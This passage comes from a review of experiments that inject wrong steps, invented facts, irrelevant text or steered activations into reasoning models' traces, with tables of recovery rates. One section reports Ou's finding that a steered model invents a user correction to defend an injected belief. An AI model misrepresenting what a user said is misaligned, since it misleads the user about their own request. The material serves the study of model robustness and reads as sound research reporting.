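| QwQ-32B | 98.9% | 99.1% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Inserting a wrong step lowered most models' accuracy barely more than inserting a correct one. The difference was at most about two percentage points for every model except the smallest, where it reached 11 points on logic. Most of the failures therefore had little to do with the injected error. QwQ-32B missed about 8% of the science answers after either kind of step, although it had solved all of those problems in one earlier attempt. A model that solves a problem once can fail on another attempt.

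The smallest model's recovery rate also depended on where the wrong step appeared. On logic problems, it recovered from 57% of wrong steps at the earliest position and 75% at the latest, although studies disagree about whether early errors do more harm in general.

Injecting invented facts gave almost the same results as injecting wrong steps. In mathematics, the average ranged from 88.5% for the smallest model to 99.6% for EXAONE-Deep-32B.

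### Were the wrong steps really wrong?

These rates are only as informative as the errors, and one of the published examples is not an error at all. The problem asks for a two-digit number. Placing a 5 in front of it produces a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is $N$, then

$$500 + N = 9N - 12$$

and $N = 64$. In the example of a wrong step, the inserted text states that the new number is 500 plus the original, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number". This is exactly what the problem says, so a model that accepted it would still get 64.

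The researchers checked the quality of their paraphrases and of the labels they used to detect doubt, but they report no similar check of the wrong steps. If many of these steps were harmless, that would help explain why they did so little damage. The published example of an invented fact is a real error. It is the claim that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the wording of the problem.

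Even a real error may not affect the answer. A model can ignore a false theorem it never needs, and late in a trace it may already have worked out the answer. In the bakery problem, a wrong sum inserted after the model has written "27 remain" would be easy to ignore. The altered traces also keep all the model's correct steps before the inserted error. Studies that begin the trace with an entire wrong solution report much lower recovery.

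### Several wrong steps in a row

Von Recum's group also inserted up to five wrong steps into a single trace, letting the model write one paragraph after each. They ran this test on the logic problems, starting 30% of the way through the trace.

| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
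| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 98% accuracy throughout. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 models, each additional wrong step added about one failure per hundred attempts, so the failure rate after five wrong steps was four or five times the rate after one. The smallest model failed more than a third of the time after one wrong step and more than half the time after five. Phi-4-reasoning-plus became slightly more accurate with more wrong steps, which suggests that something other than the injected text causes its failures.

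### Irrelevant text can do more harm than an error

Some models that recovered from almost all wrong steps recovered less often from text unrelated to the problem. In mathematics, EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from 99% of wrong steps at the earliest position but from only 49% of unrelated openings. QwQ-32B answered about 99% of attempts correctly after wrong steps, compared with 77% to 85% after a Wikipedia paragraph, and its accuracy was lowest when the paragraph came late in the trace.

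A wrong step still concerns the original problem, whereas an unrelated opening, such as a sentence introducing the question of how bias gets into machine learning models, resembles the start of a new task. In the published example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote about facial recognition before noticing that it had strayed from the problem. Recovery depends on whether a model returns to the original question as well as on whether it can tell that a statement is false.

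### Does doubt cause recovery?

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote something like "Wait" straight after an intervention, and they regard such expressions of doubt as central to how models recover. To measure doubt, they had a language model classify each of the next 20 sentences by whether it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material. In unaltered traces, the classifier marked 15.3% of sentences. The proportion rose sharply after inserted errors and irrelevant text, then returned to this baseline within about five sentences. The proportion was slightly higher in traces that ended in the right answer, and larger models showed a more consistent rise.

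The baseline is probably too high. On a test set of 400 sentences, the classifier agreed well with four human annotators, but it marked 12% of the sentences that expressed no doubt as doubtful. When the researchers grouped the sentences marked as doubtful, some of the largest groups consisted of ordinary mathematics, such as "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m". The rise after an intervention is therefore more informative than the exact proportions.

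Doubt also appeared after correct steps. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was given a correct step written by another model, it wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. So a model can write "Wait" because the text is unfamiliar or needs checking, even if it hasn't found an error.

The researchers base their case that doubt plays a causal role partly on the paraphrases. Rewording the trace reduced the proportion of doubtful sentences to 0.068 in the reworded part and 0.076 in the continuation, and it lowered accuracy in most of the models. In mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered correctly in 81% of attempts after an early paraphrase, compared with 99% after an early wrong step. The researchers conclude that the model adopts the more assertive style and stops checking itself.

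But a paraphrase changes more than the amount of doubt. Three of the R1 models wrote traces that were about 60% shorter after a paraphrase, so their accuracy may have fallen because they reasoned less in general. GPT-5.1 judged that 7% of the paraphrases in a sample of mathematics traces did not preserve the reasoning, which is too few to explain an 18-point loss in accuracy but could account for some of it. QwQ-32B wrote traces that were 44% shorter after a paraphrase and still answered 99% of the mathematics problems correctly. EXAONE-Deep-32B also lost almost no accuracy. For these two models, either the paraphrase left some doubt in the trace or they didn't need much of it.

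The researchers also tested the effect of doubt directly by adding the word "Wait" after each intervention in the logic problems. Averaged over the nine models, this changed majority robustness by the following amounts.

| Intervention | Gain at the earliest position | Gain at the latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Invented fact | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Unrelated opening | 20.5 points | 6.7 points |
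| Wikipedia text | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |

"Wait" helped a lot when the model was about to follow an unrelated topic, but it barely affected recovery from errors. The strongest models had almost no room to improve, since QwQ-32B already recovered in nearly every attempt. That does not fully explain the result, because the nine models together still failed to recover from wrong steps in about 8% of attempts at the earliest position and 4% at the latest. Perhaps the models that could benefit from doubting a wrong step usually did so anyway, and the remaining failures happened because the models could not work out the right step.

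The experiment that swapped models partway through a trace also suggests that ability matters more than style, because the smallest model recovered hardly more often on traces that QwQ-32B had begun than on its own. The researchers did not measure doubt in the swapped traces. They also did not try preventing a model from writing "Wait" and similar phrases after an error, which would test more directly whether recovery depends on those phrases.

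The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations, to distinguish altered traces from unaltered ones. The probes identified paraphrased text with up to 99.6% accuracy, higher than for most other interventions. The researchers take this as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning. However, a probe could succeed by detecting differences in vocabulary, and its accuracy does not show that the model uses those differences when deciding whether to check a step.

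### How much extra text does recovery take?

Averaged over all nine models, a wrong step made traces about 58% longer, but most of that increase came from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It wrote about 390% more text after a wrong step and 404% more after a correct one, so the error itself does not explain the extra length. Without that model, the average increase is 16% after a wrong step, 23% after an invented fact and 6% after a correct step. Errors therefore added about 10% to 17% of the original trace length beyond the effect of any interruption.

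Among the remaining eight models, the smallest again had the largest increase, with traces 32% longer after a wrong step. The others' traces grew by 9% to 20%. Irrelevant text had a larger effect, with a Wikipedia paragraph lengthening QwQ-32B's traces by 167% and the smallest model's by 665%. This could matter when a model reads web pages or the output of other programs as it reasons, because it may still reach the right answer but take several times as long.

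### Recovery from errors in a model's opening sentences

An earlier experiment found lower recovery rates, especially in models without training in long reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven open-weight models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error by moving a decimal point, swapping an operator or changing a key phrase, such as "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model continued as if it had written the altered text, and Llama 3.1 405B judged the final answer.

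In a second condition, all seven models continued from the same set of altered openings, which a separate model had written. The table compares accuracy in both conditions with accuracy on the unaltered task, using the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Only QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 are reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, own opening | GSM8K, shared opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, own opening | MATH-500, shared opening |
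|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% | 20.6% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% | 28.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
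| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

R1 scored seven points lower on GSM8K and two points lower on MATH-500 when it started from altered versions of its own openings, which is fairly close to the results of von Recum's group. The small conventional models rarely recovered. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 recovered in about half of cases and sometimes corrected the error openly, with remarks like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". Recovery therefore doesn't require training as a reasoning model, but on GSM8K both reasoning models recovered from errors in their own openings far more often than any of the other models.

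QwQ-32B-Preview was much better at recovering from errors in its own openings than in the shared ones. Silver and colleagues read its continuations and found that it began its usual self-checking only when the opening was in a suitable style. This agrees with the effect of paraphrasing on the R1-trained models. It also suggests that the two versions of QwQ differ, because the later QwQ-32B kept its accuracy when von Recum's group reworded its traces.

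The earlier study's design also made recovery harder. Silver's team kept problems that a model could not solve, and they changed the first 100 tokens, which left the model little correct work of its own to build on. Relative to accuracy without an error, every model recovered better on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. This may be because 100 tokens cover most of a short solution to a grade-school problem, leaving a conventional model little text in which to detect the error.

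### Recovering from an error and locating one

A model can reach the right answer without being able to locate the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main test of whether models can locate mistakes, BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 traces written by Google's PaLM 2, covering alphabetical sorting, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). For the first four tasks, at least three people read each trace and marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement, while a program marked the bracket traces. A model scores only if it names the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is no mistake.

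GPT-4, the best of the five models in the original study, scored 53% overall when asked about each step separately and 40% when asked about the trace as a whole. Tyen and colleagues also told a model where the mistake was, and its answers improved on all five tasks. They concluded that language models of the time could correct mistakes but could not find them.

Von Recum's group ran the same test on newer models. In their comparison, the GPT-4 figures come from the whole-trace prompt.

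| Model | Sorting | Tracking objects | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 62.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 51.6% | 7.3% | 55.3% | 9.4% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 1.4% | 67.7% | 5.2% | 26.8% | 18.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.7% | 86.3% | 31.4% | 89.4% | 42.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.2% | 94.6% | 66.9% | 90.3% | 66.7% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 88.7% |

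OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model overall, and QwQ-32B beat GPT-4 on every task. The reasoning models did improve on GPT-4, but the choice of prompt exaggerates by how much. GPT-4 scored 91% on tracking objects when it reasoned about each step in turn, about the same as o3. It scored 68% on logical deduction when it simply judged each step separately, about the same as QwQ-32B.

Some models recover well from wrong steps but are bad at locating them. Llama-Nemotron-8B found 5% of the mistakes in logical deduction, yet it reached the right answer in 97% of attempts after a wrong step in the logic problems, which include logical deduction. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B found 31% and recovered in 99%. These results are only loosely comparable, because the recovery test uses problems that every model can solve, whereas most of the traces in BIG-Bench Mistake come from problems that PaLM 2 got wrong. Still,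 the gap is plausible, because locating an error requires judging every step of someone else's reasoning, while a model can recover by solving the problem again without identifying the wrong step.

### Closed models

The location test only requires a model to read a finished trace, so it works with a closed model such as o3. The recovery test requires the experimenter to edit the model's own reasoning. Von Recum's group ran it only on open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, none released after 2025.

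Silver's team found in June 2025 that many leading closed models did not offer prefilling, which lets a model continue a half-written message. The team also left out some open models because no provider supported prefilling for them. For the models it tested through outside providers, it could not guarantee that prefilling worked as advertised. If a provider started a new message after the altered text, the model would have had an easier task than the researchers intended.

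Newer Claude models no longer support prefilling, so outside researchers can't use it to plant an error in the models' reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on corrupted solutions, but they used grade-school problems, which provide little evidence of how such a model would handle a wrong step in a long trace of its own.

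## Why do some studies find that reasoning models fail to recover?

Most of the high recovery rates come from experiments that add one wrong step to a correct trace. Some of the same models often fail in other experiments. Von Recum's study and the one by Yang and colleagues both tested the same four R1-distilled models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. In von Recum's study, the models reached the right answer after a single wrong step in at least 94% of attempts on mathematics and logic problems. When Yang's team started the models' thinking with a complete wrong solution, the models kept less than half of their normal accuracy.

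### Starting from a complete wrong solution

Yang and colleagues call a stretch of reasoning text a thought, and two of the kinds they tested contain errors. An incorrect thought addresses the right question but reaches a wrong answer, while a misdirecting thought addresses a slightly different question. The model continued reasoning from the end of the thought.

The incorrect thoughts came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the questions that this model always got right reduced the total from 2,064 to 1,240. This kept 188 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, but only 146 of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

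To create the misdirecting thoughts, OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote every question slightly so that its answer changed, and R1-distilled models solved the new versions. One original question asks for the value of a fifth-degree polynomial at 8, which is 3/56. The misdirecting thought correctly evaluates a third-degree polynomial at 6 instead, getting 1/15. In the bakery problem, such a thought might have the baker sell 10 rolls instead of 9 and conclude that 26 remain. Because the arithmetic is correct, a model that rechecks each sum will find nothing wrong and has to go back to the question to recover.

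Without any intervention, every R1-distilled model averaged more than 70% accuracy on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming. Every type of unhelpful thought lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. Incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts were among the most harmful. Injecting only the first 10% of a misdirecting thought did less damage.

Telling the models to look out for mistakes in their earlier thinking changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again." to the end of the injected thought worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Even so, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

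In a separate test, Yang's team showed the models a question and a thought and asked whether the thought had solved that question. Most models correctly identified misdirecting thoughts as having solved a different question, and larger models did so more reliably. The models still often followed such thoughts when they appeared in their own thinking, so recognising a problem when asked about it is evidently not enough for recovery.

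Incorrect thoughts are different, because the models were poor at recognising them. They judged these thoughts far less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch. The test made judging harder, since the prompt told the models not to solve the question and the researchers wrote the opening of their thinking to discourage them from trying. The models were much better at accepting correct thoughts than at rejecting incorrect ones, which suggests they tend to approve thoughts in general. So a model that follows an incorrect thought may not have noticed the mistake.

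### Do larger models recover less often?

The finding that larger models sometimes do worse comes mainly from tests with a third kind of inserted thought, one that solves an entirely unrelated question. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first 10% of such a thought, the smallest R1-distilled model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. When the researchers inserted the whole thought, the difference between model sizes largely disappeared.

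The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 16 of the successes, the model realised during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it returned to the right question only when writing the answer, and in 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures it carried on with the unrelated topic. Yet in 29 of the 30 failures, the model explicitly re-evaluated at least one detail of the unrelated problem.

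This limits what we can infer from a "Wait" in a trace, since a model can recheck its last calculation without checking whether it is answering the right question. The result also provides little evidence about whether larger models recover less often from real errors, because an unrelated opening contains no false step to find. The result matches the drop that von Recum's group saw when they replaced a step with the start of reasoning about another topic.

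### Does it matter whose message contains the error?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appeared at the start of the model's own message, which the model then continued. In the other, the user's message contained the error and the model wrote a reply. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's message}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

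Suppose a model solves the bakery problem 80% of the time when the wrong 38 is in the user's message, but only 20% of the time when it is in the model's own message. The model's blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A blind spot of zero means the error's location made no difference, and a negative one means the model did better when the error was in its own message.

The test has three parts: 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake; and 448 solutions with mistakes that language models actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that answered without a thinking phase, including four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A test on logic and object-tracking problems gave an average of 62.8%.

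Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's message. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised accuracy by 156%. The next table compares each model's accuracy, averaged over the three parts, with that of a reasoning version of the model.

| Model | No cue | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
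| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The Qwen3 rows compare the same model with its thinking mode off and on, so different parameters don't explain the difference between the outer columns. Adding the word "Wait" closed most of the gap, which is good evidence that these models could correct the errors but did not begin to do so. Part of the reason may be that they had nothing left to write. In Tsui's published example, the model's message already contains "The answer is 3", and the model stops there. Adding "Wait" forces it to continue.

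The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model fails. On the solutions with real mistakes, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 18% of cases when the error was in the user's message and 2% when it was in the model's own, a blind spot of 89%. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 78% and 48%, a blind spot of only 39%, although its accuracy fell by 30 points and Llama's by 16.

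Reasoning models mostly had blind spots near or below zero, meaning that they did about as well or better when an error was in their own message as when it was in the user's. This did not always mean that they recovered. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer on 49% of the solutions with real mistakes in both conditions, so its blind spot was under 1%. The standard limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have contributed to the failures, since a reasoning model can need more. On the trivial questions, the same model had a blind spot of 49%, scoring 91% with the error in the user's message and 46% with the error in its own.

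Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure describes the constructed test and does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in real use. When the user's message contained real mistakes that the models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known how to correct some of the others.

### Tampered results in a pasted trace

Errors in the user's message can also spread. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the results, leaving the steps that led to them intact. They pasted the altered trace into the user's message after the question rather than prefilling it, introduced it as "your previous thought", and let the model think afresh. For every model except DeepSeek-R1, the trace came from another model.

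In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The right answer is 159,973,388,714,262, and the researchers changed one digit to make it 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the correct final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but gave the tampered number as the total.

The researchers kept only problems the model had solved without help, and scored how many of the altered digits it adopted. On their scale, 0.5 means the model adopted none and 1 means it adopted all of them. These are the scores for word problems with one altered digit.

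| Model | Trace only | Told the trace may be wrong | Told the trace is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

o1's 0.67 means that it adopted the digit in about a third of cases, since a single digit is either adopted or not. Warnings helped o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made no difference for Kimi and Doubao, and made o3-mini worse. A stronger intervention, in which the researchers also started the model's answer with a statement that its previous thinking was wrong, brought DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3-mini to 0.50.

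These scores come from six word problems. On three of them, DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving a final answer. Cui and colleagues found that it tended to do this whenever they gave it a trace it had already written for the same question, even if they hadn't altered the trace. So the pasted trace itself disrupted the model, and the study has no control in which models receive an unaltered trace. The researchers also tested long additions and multiplications with one to six altered digits. All the models adopted some of these errors, though they generally resisted them more easily when the researchers altered more digits.

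Models also reasoned less when given the tampered trace, sometimes for less than 40% of the usual time. Cui and colleagues attribute this to confidence in the supplied result, which the models check only briefly. That would explain why these errors spread even though they were in the user's message, where Tsui found errors easier to correct. The difficulty of the check probably also matters. A model can immediately recognize that 1 + 1 is not 3, but to find one wrong digit in a 15-digit product, it has to redo the multiplication.

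### A false belief about the request

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, used steering instead of changing any text. Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations. Ou recorded the activations that a model produced when preparing to write a haiku about one topic, such as quarks, then added them while the model processed a request for a haiku about something else, such as a cellphone.

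The study tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. Four of the models finished their haikus reliably enough to score, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the injected topic. When asked to repeat the request word for word, the six models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 cases.

Ou then added warnings to the prompt, including one that named the true topic. Between 90% and 97% of the answers still contained the injected topic, and only 3% to 4% returned fully to the true one. Ou examined a 7-billion-parameter R1 model most closely. In 29% of its traces with a warning, the model explained the conflict by inventing something the user had done. In one case, where the user had asked about a quark and the injected topic was antibiotics, it wrote that the user had "corrected themselves and said antibiotics". Most of the other traces simply asserted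 the injected topic.

A control experiment suggests that what looks like an extreme failure to recover has a different cause. Ou left the activations alone and wrote the wrong topic into the request, followed by the same explicit warning. The 7-billion-parameter model switched to the topic named in the warning in 6 of 8 cases. The sample is small, but the result indicates that the model could use the warning when the false information was only in the text.

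An ordinary injected error leaves the question unchanged, so the model can always go back to it and solve the problem again. Ou's intervention changes how the model processes the question itself, so a model that rereads the question gets the same wrong topic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about recovery from wrong steps in a trace, but it does show that recovery depends on the model having an accurate version of the question to return to.

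### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Whose text had the error | Where the error was | Could thinking continue? | Problems kept | Trained to reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum's group | The model's own trace, plus one step by another model | 10% to 90% of the way through | Yes | Those that all nine models had solved | Yes |
| Silver's team | The model's own opening or a shared one, edited by another model | Within the first 100 tokens | Yes | All | Two of seven models |
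| Yang and colleagues, incorrect thoughts | A 1.5-billion-parameter model | A whole solution at the start of thinking | Yes | Those the small model missed at least once in five attempts | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, misdirecting thoughts | R1-distilled models answering an altered question | All or part of a solution at the start of thinking | Yes | All | Yes |
| Tsui | Simple rules, GPT-4.1 or other language models | The model's message or the user's | The model could continue its message or reply | All | Four of the 14 models in the main result, with thinking switched off. Separate tests used reasoning models |
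| Cui and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, with digits altered | Results in a trace pasted into the user's message | Yes, in a new thinking phase | Those the model had solved alone | Yes |
| Ou | Nobody's, since the text was unchanged | Internal activations | Yes | Haiku requests, with no single right answer | Yes |

Fairly direct tests suggest that reasoning training improves recovery. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces rich in self-correction, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, and Silver's team found much higher recovery in R1 than in conventional models. But a model with such training may still fail when its thinking mode is off. Qwen3-32B, for example, reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with thinking off and 89.4% with it on. Most of the failures in Tsui's main result therefore probably come from models that lacked this training or had their thinking mode switched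 off. Neither factor explains why von Recum's results differ from those of Yang and colleagues, because the two studies have four models in common and both let them think.

Tsui also tested whether it matters if the error is in the user's message or the model's. It mattered a great deal for models that answered without a thinking phase, but hardly at all for most reasoning models. The placement of incorrect thoughts in the model's own message is therefore unlikely to be the main reason reasoning models follow them in Yang's study.

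The amount of wrong text may be a better explanation. Yang and colleagues found that a complete misdirecting thought did more harm than its first tenth. In von Recum's study, the larger R1 models failed more often after five wrong steps than after one, but still solved more than 93% of the problems. Neither comparison covers the full difference between the two studies. Nobody in this group replaced more and more of a correct trace with wrong reasoning until only a wrong solution remained.

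A complete wrong solution also differs from a wrong step in two ways that these experiments did not test separately. It often ends with a stated answer, which may lead the model to stop thinking. The shorter reasoning that Cui and colleagues observed fits this explanation, as does the message that ended after "The answer is 3". A complete wrong solution also leaves the model no correct work of its own to build on, whereas von Recum's models kept their work from before the error. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require giving a model the same wrong solution with and without its final answer, and with and without a correct beginning.

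How much the cue "Wait" helps also seems to depend on the study design. In Tsui's main result, where models tended to stop after an error, it helped most of them recover. Yang's reasoning models recovered only partly with it. It added about one percentage point in von Recum's study, where the models usually questioned a wrong step without it. This suggests the cue mainly helps models that would otherwise not re-examine anything. No one has tried the same cue on the same models across all three designs.

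No one has run both filters on the same models to test how the choice of problems affects recovery. Von Recum's group kept only problems that every model could solve, which probably raises recovery, while Yang's incorrect thoughts came with harder questions. But Yang's misdirecting thoughts seriously hurt performance even on the full set of questions. In Silver's study, R1 lost only two points on MATH-500 after an altered opening, although the team had not removed problems that R1 could not solve. The filter may change recovery rates, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the studies disagree.

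## Which injected errors are repaired and which spread?

Even with the same model and injection method, only some errors reach the answer. Much depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Jia and Mu ran the largest test of this, mainly on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter Google model without reasoning training.

### Harder problems let more errors through

Jia and Mu used GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that earlier language models did badly on. They kept the 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step in each solution, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had the model continue, and labelled 21,238 continuations.

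| Question set | Accuracy on all questions, no error | Silent recovery | Explicit repair | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The same pattern appears within MMLU, where every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same five verbal errors. Propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Jia and Mu consider this their cleanest evidence and conclude that a model barely uses its written steps on problems well within its ability but depends on them as it nears its limit.

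Lucky guesses may account for part of the increase. Suppose the model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. At 36% accuracy, it would know about 15% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly, so more than half of its correct solutions would have begun as guesses. Any disturbance could easily change a guess. All seven of Jia and Mu's alterations are errors, so the experiment did not measure how many answers a harmless change would flip. Their check on whether the model took up the planted text also gives weak evidence on MMLU, where continuations with wrong answers reused 3.8% of the words found only in the planted step, compared with 1.9% for silent recoveries.

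### Separating difficulty from the type of error

Jia and Mu first used numerical errors only on GSM8K, which was also the easiest set. Errors there could have rarely spread because the problems were easy or because the errors were weak. To find out which, they added verbal errors to GSM8K solutions, such as a confident assertion of a wrong total. They also put numerical errors into multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task made up of long expressions with nested brackets. The table shows how often each kind of error spread.

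| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error spread more on the harder task. Jia and Mu then fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 continuations, using difficulty and error type to predict the chance that an error would spread. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the regression explained, and error type for 0.8%. When they entered difficulty first, error type's share rose only to 2.9%.

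These percentages understate the importance of error type. On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors spread 46 percentage points more often than verbal ones. On two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical errors spread slightly less often, and Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number there is off-topic noise. The regression largely averages out these differences. It also represents difficulty by four groups of questions, so any other difference between the groups, such as subject or answer format, counts as difficulty. Multistep arithmetic ranks as the hardest of the four, yet verbal errors spread less than half as often there as in BIG-Bench Hard as a whole.

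The sixteenfold rise from 3.9% to 64.5% is also somewhat inflated. Most of the numerical errors on GSM8K were swapped operators, which spread in only 2.6% of cases, while changed numbers spread in 8.6%. Jia and Mu made a closer comparison in a separate test by adding 1 to a number in both sets. These errors spread in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, an elevenfold rise.

Doubling the number instead of adding 1 made almost no difference on either set. Yee and colleagues had found that models recovered much more often from larger errors, but their large errors added 101, which is usually a much bigger change than doubling in a grade-school problem.

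Whether the model repairs an error probably depends on how easily it can replace the wrong value, as with GPT-4's word problems and long multiplications in Bao's experiments. In a nested expression, an intermediate result comes from several earlier operations, and the model would have to repeat them all to replace it.

### Two other models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another conventional model, and on the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model. The table gives each model's accuracy with no injected error and, after the slash, its propagation rate.

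| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors on every set, which fits the idea that difficulty is relative to the model. Numerical errors spread in about 12% of Llama's continuations on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. Verbal errors on GSM8K gave no usable comparison, because in 97.7% of cases Llama took the asserted number as the final answer and wrote nothing more.

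The R1-distilled model followed few errors anywhere, and Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training. However, they altered steps in the answer the model writes after its thinking phase. By then it had already worked through the problem, and it could have copied the right result if that text was still in its context. They also kept only answers with at least four steps, leaving 1,603 continuations, and suspect that this removed many easy MMLU questions.

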